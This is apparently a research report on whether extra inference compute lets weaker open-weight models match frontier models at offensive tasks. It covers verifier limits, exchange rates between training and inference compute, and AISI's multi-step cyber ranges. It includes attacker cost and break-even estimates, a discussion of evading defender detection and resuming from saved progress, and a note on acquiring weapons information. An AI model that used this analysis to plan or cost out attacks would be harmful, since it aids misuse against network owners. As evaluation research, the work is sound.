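Several studies from 2026 spend extra computation on the verifier rather than on more attempts. Many model judges give a single score, such as 4 out of 5, so ties are common. Kwok and colleagues instead average 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. They tested this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the judge ranked the successful one higher 74.7% of the time after one evaluation and 77.5% after sixteen.

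In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small older model, chose among five attempts by the much stronger GPT-5.5. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, but perfect selection would have raised it to 92.1%.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, explain why repeated checking stops helping. It removes random errors but makes systematic ones more consistent. If a judge prefers the wrong one of two answers in 40% of checks, the majority of 101 checks will favour the right answer about 98% of the time. If the judge prefers the wrong answer in 60% of checks, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

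Buvanesh and colleagues had two open-weight models each score their own 128 attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and puzzles. Repeated scoring made the rankings steadier, but accuracy levelled off at an average of 14.3 percentage points below coverage. They estimate that with ever more scoring, systematic errors would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking errors. Accuracy also stayed 9 points below coverage when the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks.

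Using different judges helps if they make different mistakes. Iyengar replaced one judgement with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, this raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and left final accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA, where the judges had fewer mistakes in common, it raised final accuracy by 4.8 points when the model made 64 attempts.

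A stronger judge can also narrow the gap between two models, because a weaker model's mistakes are easier to spot. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5 on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, though, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than a judge with 7 billion parameters. People who rely on an open-weight model because they lack access to the best model also can't use the best model as a judge.

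The largest gain came from breaking the check into parts. The method in *FineVerify* (2026) splits a research question into smaller questions and checks each against evidence. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding information through many searches, accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16 and was still rising. Methods that gave each answer one overall score levelled off or improved only slowly. Repeated sampling should therefore work better on tasks whose parts can be checked separately, even if the whole is hard to check.

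### Which dangerous tasks are easy to check

How much these limits protect against misuse depends on how hard it is to test an answer in practice. In the earlier example, about 11 accepted answers include one that works, and a user would have to test them to find it.

In many hacking contests, contestants try to capture a flag, a secret string of characters hidden on the target system. The contest's server immediately confirms the right string and almost never accepts a wrong one. Testing 11 candidates takes seconds, and the user could just as well skip the imperfect verifier and test all 1,000.

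Exploits are nearly as easy to check if the attacker can install the target software. They can run each candidate on their own copy, see whether it gives them control, and reset the machine. Some false positives remain, because an exploit that works on the copy may fail on a real target with a different version or settings.

Unknown flaws vary more in how easily they can be confirmed. Some crash the program, which tools can detect automatically. Others, such as a missing permission check, cause no visible fault, so an expert has to read the report or build an exploit to find out whether the flaw is real, and false alarms use up that expert's time.

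Attackers trying to break into a live network can usually tell whether they got in, but failed attempts may alert the defenders, so attackers can't count on having 11 tries.

Laboratory protocols are the hardest to check. An expert can rule out obvious mistakes on paper, but a real test takes materials, equipment and often weeks of work. If each trial took two weeks, 11 in a row would take five months. Having the model write more protocols wouldn't shorten the testing, because the same share of accepted protocols would work. Poor technique can also make a trial fail, so a protocol that works may still fail a real test.

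## How much extra compute replaces a better model?

Even someone who can recognise a success has to pay for the failed attempts that come before it. A weaker model is a practical substitute only if those attempts cost less than access to a stronger model, or if the user can afford them when the stronger model isn't available.

### From spending curves to an indifference curve

A tester can run two models at several budgets and record how the score of each rises with spending. With invented numbers for a set of hacking tasks, the results might look like this:

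| Spending per task | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | 30% |
| $10 | 20% | 50% |
| $100 | 30% | 65% |
| $1,000 | 35% | 70% |
| $10,000 | 35% | 70% |

The stronger model needs $1 of inference compute to reach a score of 30%, and the weaker one needs $100. These are two points on the indifference curve for 30%, which contains every combination of model quality and inference compute that gives this score. Testing more models adds more points to the curve.

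At a score of 30%, the weaker model costs 100 times as much as the stronger one. At 35%, it needs $1,000 while the stronger model needs less than $2, a ratio of more than 500. The weaker model never reaches 50%, so there is no ratio at that score. The ratio would be the same at every score only if the weaker model's curve were the stronger one's shifted sideways, which is roughly what Brown and colleagues saw within families of models.

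In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested successive generations of frontier models on seven benchmarks. At large compute budgets, the newer models scored higher mainly because they solved more tasks and solved them more reliably, and they did not consistently use fewer tokens. Matching a newer model with an older one should therefore get harder as the target score rises.

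On a graph with model quality on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical, an indifference curve, which joins the combinations that reach the same score, looks like an L with a rounded corner. On the steep left side, models are barely good enough, so making up for a small loss of quality takes a huge amount of compute. Models further left can't reach the score at all. On the flat right side, models already succeed in one short attempt, so improving them further saves almost no compute. Compute substitutes for quality only around the corner, a region that often spans a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*.

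The trade-off between extra compute and a better model differs for each task and target score. The same open-weight model could rebuild a known exploit with a feasible amount of extra sampling, yet be too weak to invent a new one with any practical amount.

### Exchange rates from games and mathematics

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. Jones tested the networks at different stages of training, varied the size of this search from 1 position to 512, and rated how well each combination played.

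On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with a tenth of the compute would need about fifteen times as much search to play equally well. This trade-off had limits. More training could no longer save search once the search was down to a single position, and each network's play eventually stopped improving with more search.

Jones had expected computation during play to substitute for training much less well than it did. Jones suggests this is because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise. An attacker with one target has the same advantage. But a Hex program's search builds on partial results and uses the exact rules of the game, so it is more efficient than independent attempts at an open-ended task.

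The most useful figures on repeated sampling come from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who compared several ways of trading training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how far each trade can go. If success is hard to verify, repeated sampling can make up for at most 10 times less training compute, and this takes about 28 times more inference compute. If success is easy to verify, it can make up for as much as 1,000 times less training compute, but this takes a million times more inference compute.

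When answers are easy to check, inference compute can replace training compute over a much wider range, but the exchange rate is no better. Throughout that range, each tenfold cut in training compute requires a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Exploits that an attacker can test on a private copy of the software are easy to check, while laboratory protocols are hard to check.

These estimates predate reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. A single attempt by a current model therefore already uses some of the inference compute that Villalobos and Atkinson counted as extra, so repeated attempts may add less.

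*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a similar rate, with ten times more inference worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training (the first stage of a language model's training). It isn't independent support, because Ord takes the figures from Villalobos and Atkinson. Ord also argues that misuse may need only a few answers, such as information for getting hold of a chemical or biological weapon. Someone seeking those answers may be able to spend a hundred times more on each request, which a company serving millions of users can't do, and more models then become good enough for that purpose.

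The rate also depends on how hard the problem is for the weaker model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell et al., 2024) compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times its size on mathematics problems. The large model answered each problem once. The small one could make many attempts, revise its answers or search with a verifier. Snell and colleagues chose the best mix of these methods for each level of difficulty.

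They gave both models the same total compute, training included. A model with M times more parameters, given the same training data, costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. If the user sticks with the small model and spends the whole difference on inference, its inference compute can grow by a factor of:

M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens / inference tokens)

The factor of 3 is used because training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. With M = 14, the small model gets about 258 times its usual inference compute if it generates 0.16 tokens over its lifetime for every training token. If it generates 22 tokens per training token, it gets only about 16 times as much, because the compute saved on training is then small compared with the compute used to run the model.

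The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems or with light use, while the large model usually did better on the hardest problems or with heavy use. None of the methods helped much on hard problems. The small model also used more than plain repeated sampling, and choosing the right mix of methods sometimes matched best-of-n with a quarter of the compute.

Unlike the developer in this comparison, someone who downloads an open-weight model was never going to train one, so they have no saved training compute to use for inference. But they can use more compute than the larger model would, and if that model is restricted, they may accept a method that wastes 99% of its computation. The result about difficulty therefore matters most to them, because even a large amount of compute helped little on hard problems.

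Snell's later thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), adds that using more compute at inference slows answers and requires repeating work on related problems. An attacker with a thousand similar targets may have to run much the same search a thousand times, whereas a skill has to be trained into a model only once.

The length of tasks a model can handle is another way to express the exchange rate. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests, with made-up data, that a model's cost at first grows in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's would. Beyond some length, the cost grows much faster, though better models reach that point at longer tasks. In its example for tasks that are easy to check, doubling the length takes eight times the compute, so tasks four times as long would take 64 times the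 compute. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can do has doubled about every eight months. At both rates, a model that never changed would need about 512 times its original compute to keep up for two years.

### A newer estimate and its problems

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, uses published benchmark results to estimate how many extra tokens make up for less training compute in recent language models. He grouped the models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. He then found how many tokens models at each level of training compute needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models at one level needed 1.6 million tokens, and models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300.

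He concludes from this that using a tenth of the training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). But 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The corrected figure is almost the same as Jones's for Hex.

The difference in training compute is also imprecise. Each group covers half an order of magnitude, so a model from the higher-compute group may have had 3 to 32 times the training compute of a model from the lower-compute group. Training compute for most closed models is itself an estimate.

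A larger problem, which Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, is that tokens are a poor measure of compute because smaller models need less computation for each token. Under the standard rule for using training compute efficiently, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters. If the two groups followed this rule, 14.4 times as many tokens would take only about 4.6 times as much computation. Real models depart from the rule in different ways, so the size of the correction is unclear, but it makes the weaker models look better than the token counts do.

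The method also compares different models. Those that used more tokens were often newer, and may have scored higher for reasons unrelated to the tokens. The results therefore don't show how a single weak model would score if it ran longer. They also don't directly measure the effect of repeated sampling, which Ruiloba Portilla leaves to future work.

He gets closer to a controlled comparison by using gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. Both have settings for how long they reason before answering, so one can see how much each gains from extra tokens. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model uses 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token and the smaller one 3.6 billion. A token from the larger model therefore takes only about 1.4 times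 as much computation, although the model has more than five times as many parameters in total.

The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests how well models use software tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally benefited more from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks.

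On hard tasks, the gap between the two models grows when both get more tokens, and extra tokens do less to make up for missing training. Ruiloba Portilla writes in one passage that inference substitutes for training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks", but his own slopes and the results of Snell and colleagues point the other way. The slopes are rough, since each comes from only two reasoning settings.

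In most of these estimates, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs between 10 and 30 times more inference compute to reach the same score. The estimates agree partly because researchers can calculate a rate only when both models reach the same score, which excludes tasks the weaker model can't do.

Developers can also make their models better suited to repeated attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes model size, amount of training data and number of attempts together. If users will make many attempts, it is better to train a smaller model on more data than usual, because each attempt then takes less compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers are already doing this, probably to make their models cheaper to run. Model size relative to what the standard rule recommends has halved about every 15 months.

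### What one success costs

Training compute is an awkward measure for comparing an open-weight model with a restricted one. Developers of closed models rarely disclose it, and two models with the same amount can differ a lot in quality. Someone choosing between them can compare the cost of a success instead. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this as:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate per attempt

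If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 4% of the time, the cost-of-pass is $50, averaged over many tasks of the same difficulty. If the success rate is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite. When the success rate is low, a budget equal to the cost-of-pass gives about a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance requires about three times that budget.

Erol and colleagues compared the cost of correct answers from ten models from 2024 and early 2025, assuming that the user would hire a human expert whenever that was cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, o1 was cheaper because Llama almost always failed. A correct answer cost $2.85 on average with o1 and an expert to fall back on, and $15.33 with Llama and the same expert.

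They also found that majority voting rarely justified the compute it used. This is less discouraging for someone with a reliable test, who can stop at the first success, whereas voting requires the full set of attempts even when the first answer is right.

### A break-even calculation for hacking

At AISI's July 2026 prices, a 100-million-token run cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June.

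Suppose Opus completes an attack in 50% of its runs, at $85 per run. DeepSeek would have the same chance of success for $85 if it succeeded in about 1% of its runs. The break-even rate is slightly lower if the user stops at the first success and keeps the remaining money. Opus's cost-of-pass, the average cost per success, is $170, and DeepSeek matches that at a 0.7% success rate. GLM-5.2, which costs a little over half as much per run as Opus, would have to succeed in 27% of its runs to match it.

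AISI averaged ten runs per model on its 32-step range. That is too few to show whether a model's success rate reaches 1%, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would still fail all ten runs about 90% of the time.

Price per run is also an imperfect comparison, because models use different numbers of tokens to solve the same task. On short tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. That makes DeepSeek about 45 times cheaper per solved task, compared with 71 times cheaper per run.

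These prices also went out of date within weeks. In August, DeepSeek raised its rates and began charging double at peak hours. Even off-peak, output rose to 2.25 times its old price, new input to 1.5 times, and cached input to 6 times (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek不再白菜价？*). Cached input is text the provider has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long run, which the model reads again at each step.

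The price of cached input matters most here. Before the increase, it was $0.003625 per million tokens, the lowest rate in Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*. A run of 100 million tokens could have cost $1.19 only if about 98% or more of them were cached. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* now lists cached input at $0.022 off-peak and $0.044 at peak hours. With the same mix of tokens, AISI's run would cost roughly $3.40 to $4.00 off-peak and twice that at peak. If the price of Opus stayed the same, $85 would buy 21 to 25 DeepSeek runs off-peak, and DeepSeek would need a success rate of about 3% to match Opus. At peak hours, it would need about 6%.

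Users don't have to pay DeepSeek's prices, since other companies can host the model and charge less, and anyone with the weights can run it privately. AISI used other providers, so it may have paid different prices.

The calculation leaves out several costs that fall more heavily on the model that needs more attempts.

If an expert spends $5 worth of time checking each run, checking the 71 DeepSeek runs costs $355, far more than the runs themselves. Adding $5 to the cost of each run for both models raises DeepSeek's break-even success rate at the July price from 0.7% to 3.4%. Adding $50 raises it to 19%. As checking gets more expensive, the price of the model matters less, and the cheaper model has to succeed almost as often as the better one to break even.

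Running a model privately also takes hardware. The smaller gpt-oss model can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. The most capable open-weight models are much bigger. An attacker can rent machines or pay a company that hosts the model, but the company may keep records or notice the misuse. A private machine costs money while it sits idle, whereas a commercial host spreads that cost over many customers.

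Independent attempts can run at the same time, but only with enough machines. If a run takes ten hours, 71 runs one after another take about a month. During that time, the target's owner may install an update that fixes the flaw.

On a live network, each attempt may also alert the defenders. If every run has a 2% chance of doing so, one Opus run will probably go unnoticed, but 71 DeepSeek runs have a 76% chance of raising at least one alarm. Attackers can avoid most of this risk by rehearsing on a private copy of the network. If they can't, a single attempt with the better model may be much more useful than 71 with the weaker one.

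## On which tasks do more attempts stop helping?

Paying for 71 runs of a cheaper model instead of one run of an expensive model makes sense only if the cheaper model succeeds at least about once in a hundred runs. On a long task, its success rate can be far lower, even if it does each part well.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose an attack has 32 sequential steps, and a model completes each step with probability s. If a single failure ends the run, the whole run succeeds with probability s^32. At 90% per step, the run succeeds 3.4% of the time, so about 20 runs give an even chance of at least one success. At 80% per step, it succeeds 0.08% of the time, and an even chance takes about 875 runs.

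The average number of tries depends heavily on whether the model can go back to the last completed step after a failure. If it can, each step takes 1/s tries and the whole attack takes 32/s. If it has to start again from the first step, the attack takes (s^−32 − 1) / (1 − s).

| Success per step | Success of a whole run | Runs for an even chance | Average tries at steps, starting over after each failure | Average tries at steps, resuming from the last completed one |
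|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 3 | 83 | 34 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 20 | 281 | 36 |
| 80% | 0.08% | 875 | 6,306 | 40 |
| 70% | 0.001% | 63,000 | 302,000 | 46 |

When the success rate per step falls from 90% to 80%, a model that has to start over after each failure needs 22 times as much work, while one that can resume needs only about four more tries. At 80% per step, an even chance of success would take 875 runs, which would cost about $1,040 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's July price. Many attackers could afford that. At 50% per step, an even chance would take three billion runs.

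Real steps also differ in difficulty. If 31 steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 1% of the time, a whole run succeeds 0.7% of the time, and about 94 runs give an even chance of at least one success. If the model can't do that one step at all, no number of runs is enough. Ten complete runs would seldom distinguish these two cases.

A model in a long run already gets some of the benefit of resuming, because when its attack on one machine fails, it still controls the machines it took earlier and can try something else. It fails for good only when it runs out of tokens or reaches a state it can't recover from, so s is the chance of getting past a step before that happens. A new independent run starts without any of this progress. Testers can keep the progress by copying the state of the simulated network and starting a hundred runs from the copy, and attackers can do the same if they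 have their own copy of the target.

On a live network, saved progress is whatever the attacker still holds, such as a stolen password or control of one machine. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case of one AI model building on a different model's earlier progress, which saved time and money. But defenders can take that progress away by changing the password, fixing the exploited flaw or disconnecting the machine.

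Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability s, and each failed try has probability d of alerting defenders, who then remove the attacker completely. The attacker gets through a step before being removed with probability s / (s + (1 − s)d). With s = 80% and d = 10%, 45% of campaigns complete all 32 steps. At d = 50%, only 2.3% do, and if defenders notice every failure, the share falls back to 0.08%. Resuming therefore helps on a live network only while most failures go unnoticed. AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. RAND argues that tests of hacking ability should include defenders.

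### Larger budgets in hacking tests

Spending tokens on one long run may work better than splitting them among many shorter ones, because a long run keeps the progress it has made. AISI studied large token budgets with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the two organisations let models from November 2025 and earlier run much longer than testers usually allow, with limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. When a run's history grew too long for a model to read at once, software compressed it so that the model could continue.

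Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, many of which lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake.

Growth of this kind never quite stops, but each further gain takes many times more tokens. As an illustration, AISI describes a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If that trend continued, gaining another 25 percentage points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

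Whether 25 separate runs of 2 million tokens would do better than one run of 50 million depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The 25 runs would solve 72% of the tasks if every task had a 5% chance of being solved in each run, but only 5% if the model always solved one task in twenty and never the rest. The curve for longer runs doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

Irregular's cost per success, which is the same measure as cost-of-pass, helps decide when to stop a run. It is high with a very small budget because few runs finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go mostly to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or gone down a dead end. Near the lowest point, someone who can recognise a success does better to start a new run than to continue the old one. At AISI's limit, runs cost only about $10 on average and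 never more than $60.

AISI warns that there were too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and that the pattern may not hold outside hacking. Results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

### Seven benchmarks under the same rules

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI looked at a wider range of tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which appeared in June 2026. They ran three generations of models from each of two developers, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI, on five benchmarks:

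- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert-level questions from many disciplines.
- HealthBench Hard: 100 medical conversations, with marking criteria from doctors.
- FrontierMath: 12 very hard mathematics problems.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0: 86 tasks for a model that types commands.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software engineering tasks.

The analysis also includes earlier AISI results on two hacking benchmarks: a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks (ten models, 50 million tokens per run) and the 32-step range (five models, 100 million tokens). This brings the total to twelve models, including Mythos Preview. All twelve are closed, so the older ones stand in for weaker open-weight models.

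Each model ran each task five times without feedback and five times with it, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. Without feedback, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned. A separate model ended runs that kept producing the same answer. In both conditions, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, so the figures measure coverage and not the ability to pick the right answer.

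The table shows averages across the six models. Gains are in percentage points, except HealthBench's gain from a larger budget, which is in points on its own scale. The last two columns compare one long run with ten short runs that together use the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Largest budget per run | Gain over the usual budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | One long run | Ten short runs |
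|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The usual token budgets vary widely between tasks, which explains part of the differences in the second column. Testers already allow up to about 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, so raising the limit to 30 million less than doubles it. The usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, is 64,000. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from each tenfold increase.

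Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where it let a model drop a wrong answer and keep looking. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't find answers by elimination. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept repeating itself, so giving those runs more tokens would not have helped. An attacker who can test exploits on a private copy of the target gets feedback, while someone with an untested laboratory protocol does not.

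Splitting a token budget across ten short runs beat using it all on one long run by a wide margin on the two benchmarks made up of questions. The margin was much smaller on the other three, where a model has to build on its own work over many steps. On those, splitting helped only when the total budget was large enough for each run to make progress. This took at least 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. For some of the newest models, ten short runs solved fewer FrontierMath problems than one long run. Older models generally benefited more from splitting, which is mildly encouraging for someone who has only a weaker model and plans to run it many times.

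The measured HealthBench gain is probably too large, though, because a small model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers. On 271 answers where two stronger models roughly agreed on the mark, GPT-4o-mini's mark was more than 0.2 too high (on a scale where 1 is perfect) in 17% of cases and more than 0.2 too low in 18%. Ten runs count as a success if any one of them gets a high enough mark, which favours answers that GPT-4o-mini overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but that applies to averages. The Humanity's Last Exam result is more reliable, because the same marker accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

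### Reach, reliability and the limits of five attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also asked why newer models score higher, and split the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach was the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two runs. Reliability was the share of runs in which it solved those tasks, and efficiency was the number of output tokens it needed to solve them.

Reach, the chance that a task is within a model's ability, grew with newer models on all six benchmarks analysed. The 32-step range was left out because it has only one task. Reliability, the success rate on tasks within reach, grew on five benchmarks, and token use fell on four. All three improved on the capture-the-flag tasks. For a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty, the newest model's estimated reach was about 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's. Its reliability was about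 22 points higher, and it used about a quarter as many tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, reach grew by only 3.5 points and reliability by 10.

Repeated sampling with an older hacking model will help little if newer models are ahead mainly because they solve tasks it can't. But the study requires two successes in five runs, and a model can miss that standard on tasks it sometimes solves. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts will miss it 92% of the time, even though 50 attempts would almost certainly produce a solution. At a success rate of 1%, the model will miss it 99.9% of the time and will usually fail all five attempts. So some of the tasks the study counts as newly solvable may be ones the older model could already solve occasionally, with the success rate rising, for example, from 1% to 60%.

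Five failures in a row don't show that a task is impossible for a model. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only success rates above 45%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 straight failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Requiring two successes is reasonable for a study of what models can do dependably, since it screens out lucky solutions, but a task that doesn't meet this requirement might still be solved with more attempts.

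### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model is given initial access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and figure out how unfamiliar software works. AISI counts how many steps the model completes.

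Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. The version AISI tested first finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If all 32 steps were equally hard, these results would correspond to success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the success rate for the whole range. At the observed rates, three runs of the earlier version would be slightly more likely to produce a success than one run of the newer version. With only ten runs each, the difference between the versions could also be luck.

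Models further behind don't finish. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, stopped making progress well before using its 100 million tokens. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 also stalled partway. AISI points out that the record of a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble keeping a long plan going.

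AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, has no weaknesses planted for models to find, unlike The Last Ones. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether a model can discover its own attack path in a network that follows good security practice.

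GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AISI (2026), *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 (Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

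AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the newer Astra a head start. A watched network might have been much harder to hack. In separate tests reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model was about as good as Sol at avoiding detection (52% against 51%) and did not break into any fully hardened target.

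### Rare success or a missing ability

Sol may have had a small chance of solving Zero Energy on each run, in which case enough runs would have produced a success. Or the attack may have required something Sol couldn't do, and more runs would not have helped.

On a task with many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can cause a sudden change from no successes to nothing but successes, even without a new ability. Suppose an attack takes 100 equally hard steps. A model that manages each with 95% probability finishes 0.6% of its runs, and one that manages each with 99.9% finishes 90%. The weaker model would almost always fail all of a dozen runs, but it would have an even chance of at least one success in about 117.

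Irregular's results on short challenges fit this explanation. Sol succeeded 94% of the time at simulated network attacks and 85% of the time at finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time at both. At 94% per step, Sol would complete a chain of 32 steps 14% of the time, and at 85% it would do so 0.6% of the time. These figures are rough because Irregular's challenges are not the steps of Zero Energy. Sol had also solved all 22 of the medium and hard short challenges at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so it could solve them, but not reliably.

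Sol did worse on Irregular's harder tests, solving only 19 of the 197 challenges in FrontierCyber and 7 of 11 long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra later solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Constantin reports that in Zero Energy, AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before. If finding an unplanned route depends on that kind of work, and Sol never or almost never does it, a thousand runs of Sol would mostly fail in the same way.

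The evidence mostly suggests that weaker models fail at known kinds of attack because they are unreliable. When they fail to find a way into an unfamiliar, well-built network, it is more plausible that they lack the ability. Neither conclusion is firm, because nobody has published hundreds of runs by a weaker model on either range.

The difference between a low success rate and zero also matters less in practice when several steps are hard. If three steps each succeed 1% of the time, a whole run succeeds at most once in a million tries, which most attackers would find as useless as zero. But an attacker who can save progress after each step needs only about 300 tries on average across the three steps. For a weaker model, being able to rehearse an attack piece by piece may therefore matter more than the number of complete runs.

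### A test that would tell them apart

The most informative experiment would start many attempts just before the point where runs usually fail. Suppose a weaker model usually gets stuck at step 12 of The Last Ones. A tester could save the network's state and the model's notes after step 11, then start 3,000 runs from there with 2.5 million tokens each. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's July price, this would cost about $90.

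If 30 of the runs get past step 12, the success rate at that step is about 1%. The tester can save the new state, repeat the procedure at the next obstacle, and multiply the rates to estimate how often a complete run would succeed. This works even when success is too rare to observe in complete runs.

If no run gets past step 12, the tester can give the model the solution to that step and let it continue. If the model then finishes the range, it was missing one particular skill, but if it soon gets stuck again, it has a more general weakness. The tester can also present step 12 as a separate short task, without the history of the first 11 steps. If the model can solve it there, the problem is managing a long run, which better software around the model may fix without new training.

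The 3,000 runs should start from several saved states, because an earlier action, such as locking an account, may have made step 12 impossible from any one state. Some runs should also have much larger token budgets, since AISI found tasks that models solved only after 10 million tokens.

Even after 3,000 failed tries, the true success rate could be just under 0.1%. At three cents a try, an attacker could exploit a rate that low for about $30. An attacker with $10,000 could make more than 300,000 tries. If a tester made the same number and saw no success, the true rate could still be high enough that the attacker would probably succeed. The tester therefore needs a larger budget than the attacker's to rule out the danger.

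## How far behind are open-weight models, and how much of the lag can extra attempts remove?

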